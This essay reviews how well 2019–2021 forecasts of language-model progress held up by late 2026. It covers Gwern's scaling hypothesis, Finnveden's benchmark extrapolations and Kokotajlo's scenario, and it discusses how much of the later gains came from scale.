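Marcus's advice to invest in other approaches is hard to judge for a different reason. Developers added a great deal to text prediction, including reinforcement learning and proof checkers, which use the kind of explicit symbolic rules he favours. But they added these to large Transformers that had first learned from text, rather than starting again with built-in concepts of objects and causes, as his article would have suggested.

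### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, some people who knew GPT-2 well were unimpressed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who had built a chatbot on GPT-2, wrote that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", meaning the same kind of network made larger. He also criticized the tests and wanted a closer look at how results changed with the number of examples in the prompt.

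This description was accurate. GPT-3 had nearly the same design and training task as GPT-2, with 117 times the parameters. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen found the same facts alarming. GPT-3 used an old design, trained in about the simplest way possible, and its loss was still falling along the predicted curve. Gwern had expected the gains to be shrinking by the time models reached 100 billion parameters. He inferred that models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and worth building.

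The two also more or less agreed that the usual benchmarks didn't make GPT-3 look remarkable. Gwern wrote that nobody could have guessed from its scores on LAMBADA or similar tests how inventive its writing would be. They disagreed about whether the continuation of a trend is news. That continuation was the most useful finding in the paper for anyone trying to predict the next model.

The same blogger, signing as nost (2021), later complained in *larger language models may disappoint you* that nearly everyone was either too impressed by the growth of language models or not impressed enough. That is a fair description of the debate at the time, but it is too general to check against what happened.

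### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern distinguished a strong version of the scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to OpenAI, from a weaker one, which he attributed to DeepMind. Under the strong version, once researchers have a network design that can scale, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more varied data. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Under the weaker version, large networks are necessary, but researchers must still invent the right parts one by one.

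To argue that text prediction would be enough, he described what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. An untrained program needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4. Learning which words go together takes it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, a few sentences at a time can pass for human writing. People score about 0.7 on the same task.

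By then, almost every remaining error involves something people would call thinking. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has to guess between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Losing track of whether a character is alive adds even less on average, because it so rarely matters. Gwern concluded that a model would have to reason about causes, motives and physical events to close the whole gap.

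He also set out why this might fail in practice. The necessary text might not exist, the required networks might be impossibly large, or a model might spend all its capacity on memorising facts and never learn to reason. His argument was about the end of the curve, and he left open whether anyone could reach it. When asked what a model with a given loss could do, he answered "I don't know".

Several of Gwern's forecasts can be checked. He expected models to reach trillions of parameters, and they did, although MAI-Base-2 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. He also expected models to beat many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, and named WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 had scored 77.7 percent on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, compared with about 94 percent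 for people, so GPT-4 closed most of the gap between GPT-3 and people.

His forecast of the loss is less reliable. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same units GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the fall was roughly a quarter. If anything, this makes GPT-3 more surprising, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the same new abilities. His forecast that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of 1.24 also assumes that the power law continues with no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' later formula for Chinchilla has a floor of about 1.7 or 1.8, though for a different collection of text.

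Gwern's clearest mistake was to think that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". DeepMind, which he had singled out as uninterested, trained a larger model, Gopher, within about a year. In his May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, he wrote that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that scaling had come to seem boringly obvious. In the original essay he had also asked whether people would soon be planning models 100 times larger, trained on images and video too, at the centre of agents that learn thousands of tasks such as coding. The answer, in a note added in October 2025, was "Roughly, yes."

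### Extending GPT-3's curves

Later in 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* addressed the same question, using the test results of all eight GPT-3 models to estimate how much more compute would bring scores close to the maximum.

He grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible score. For example, guessing gives 25 percent on a test with four options, so a score of 70 percent becomes 45/75, or 0.6. He then plotted the results against each model's loss instead of its size. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which he considered far more than the small ones needed, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of larger models. He extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to convert each loss into an amount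 of compute.

Most categories improved at similar, steady rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and a reasoning test of questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic scores had jumped because arithmetic is a narrow skill that becomes easy once a model learns the method. This was an early view on what became the dispute over emergence. GPT-3's average score across all categories was about what the smaller models' results had suggested.

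He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, or about $1 billion worth at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough, and thought success was more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times as much. He thought better methods and cheaper hardware would bring the eventual cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

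GPT-4 is the closest available test of Finnveden's forecast. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train the model, but Epoch AI estimates about 70 times as much as for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent, up from GPT-3's 79.3 and about the same as people. On DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts in a paragraph, it scored 80.9, up from 36.5 but still well below people's 96. With a 70-fold increase in compute, the model had therefore reached about human level on some tests but not others, a slightly better result than Finnveden's central guess. This was probably partly because Chinchilla's training rule made training more efficient. Finnveden had said he wouldn't be surprised by a 10- or 100-fold gain in efficiency within five years.

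His estimate of the available training data has also held up. He thought developers could find at least ten times the trillion or so tokens in Common Crawl, and MAI-Base-2 trained on 50 trillion tokens. He also worried that very large models might cost a cent for every word they read or wrote, which would be too expensive for small routine jobs. At the cost Wan and Chen reported, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes about 760 words of a long story for a cent.

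Finnveden expected such models to handle customer service, scheduling and research assistance, but not most of the economy. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. Systems far more capable than those he had in mind have not yet taken over most work, which supports his caution about how quickly businesses would change.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

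The most detailed forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. His *What 2026 looks like*, from August 2021, narrates the next five years as a history. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then assumed it was true and wrote 2023, and so on through the later years. He expected events to diverge from his story quickly, and invited critics to show an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

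His evidence was GPT-3 and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's work on trends in compute. He told Collier in 2026 that he had mostly asked what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot with further training. A chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, and several models can then divide a task and check one another's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and people now call them agents.

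| Year in the story | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT appeared that November |
| 2023 | Training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue to pay for them | Broadly right; OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by December |
| 2024 | No much larger models; the biggest run takes 5 × 10^25 operations | Partly right; Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, but some developers trained larger models |
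| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | Wrong; it got worse |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips | Right, but the export controls began in 2022 |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges and splits the internet into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | An AI did this in 2022 |
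| 2026 | Assistants become useful for real work | Right |

His entry for 2025 is the most impressive, because most of the discussion in 2021 was about size. It was still a little late, since he predicted that models that write notes to themselves would still wander off into gibberish in 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. The assistants he described also closely match later products. His example for 2022 was the dream of a program that would obey "Buy me a USB stick" by comparing prices and placing the order. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's agents, called Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases for subscribers paying $20 a month.

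He was wrong about how developers would train these assistants. In the story, they train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and the skills carry over to other work. Developers instead built practice environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems, as he told Collier. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and hadn't considered how much it would cost to process the images.

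Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda was the least accurate. In his story, by 2026 conservatives, liberals, China and Russia each have their own censored part of the internet, and one religious coalition has its own email program. He accepts that he was probably wrong, but he isn't very confident, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

Neither of the published scorecards is independent. Kokotajlo graded his own predictions in the interview, although Collier pressed him on the misses. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, but Alexander wrote the later forecast *AI 2027* with him. However, the entries in the table are specific enough for readers to check, and the record is good even on a stricter count.

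### What the systems of late 2026 can do

None of these writers named a date by which AI would do research mathematics, and the change was abrupt when it came. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. The best score on its top level, Tier 4, was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

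Gwern had wished for a test of flexible thinking modelled on François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of visual puzzles. The corpus's latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, and leading models then scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard software, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

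Models are less reliable at long practical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Models' judgement is weaker still. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang had three new models choose the better of two research proposals. Two did about as well as chance and one did worse.

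Gwern's essay places both logical reasoning and remembering whether a character is alive among the last things a text predictor would learn. Models could do research mathematics while they could still lose track of a character in a novel, a combination that would have seemed odd in 2020.

### How much of the credit belongs to scale?

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best evidence for the scaling hypothesis. OpenAI changed little except the number of parameters and the amount and variety of training text, yet GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without a mistake, whereas GPT-2 had miscounted trophies.

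Scale explains less of what happened after 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown six- to sevenfold in the 14 months when the best FrontierMath score rose from 5 to 97.6 percent. By Chinchilla's formula, that much extra compute closes about a quarter of the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss possible. That improvement probably isn't enough to explain the higher scores on its own. Reinforcement learning, extra time to reason and proof checkers probably account for much of the rest. These methods help far more with mathematics than with writing a novel, which fits the uneven abilities of the 2026 models.

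Reinforcement learning also depends on a model's earlier training, since it can reward only successes that occur. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to reward. A larger model that solves it once in 20 attempts will produce about 50 correct solutions to reinforce in the same 1,000. Large-scale training on text prediction gives a model that starting ability. This is one reason to think the gains from size and from post-training multiply rather than add, though nobody can measure each contribution exactly without training many large models in which only one ingredient changes.

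The answer also depends on which version of the scaling hypothesis is being judged. Nobody has shown that predicting text would have been enough by itself, and developers stopped relying on it alone before anyone found out. A broader version, that simple learning methods keep improving with more computation of any kind, has held up much better. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning at answer time are both ways to use more compute. Gwern's essay had already described text prediction as the base of a system to which reinforcement learning would be added.

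### What made the better forecasts better

The best forecasters worked from a rate of change. Gwern and Finnveden used results from the four sizes of GPT-2 and the eight sizes of GPT-3, which showed how fast failures were disappearing. Marcus's examples of failures were genuine, and GPT-2 was unreliable at arithmetic, but a list of one model's failures couldn't show that rate.

Forecasting average scores also helped. Epoch AI later found averages easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Finnveden's combined curve was steady even though arithmetic scores jumped and scores on the adversarial reasoning test hardly changed.

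Forecasts about technology were more accurate than forecasts about what people would do. Gwern underestimated how quickly companies would copy OpenAI. Kokotajlo overestimated how quickly factories would make enough chips and how eagerly governments and parties would use AI for propaganda. OpenAI, too, was more accurate about what its models would be able to write than about what people would do with the text.

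People remember these successful forecasts partly because they came true, and have forgotten many others from the same years. Kokotajlo says that he was lucky with the exact years, and that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to have matched general human abilities by now. A fair comparison of optimists and sceptics would need all the forecasts from 2019 to 2021, including those that proved badly wrong.

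Kokotajlo's story is still the most useful forecast to learn from, because he made so many separate, dated claims. He was right about assistants, was wrong about the games that would lead to them, and predicted export controls two years too late. Alexander's claim about a near-infinite computer and OpenAI's undated trends also held up, but they would have done so in almost any future in which AI kept improving.
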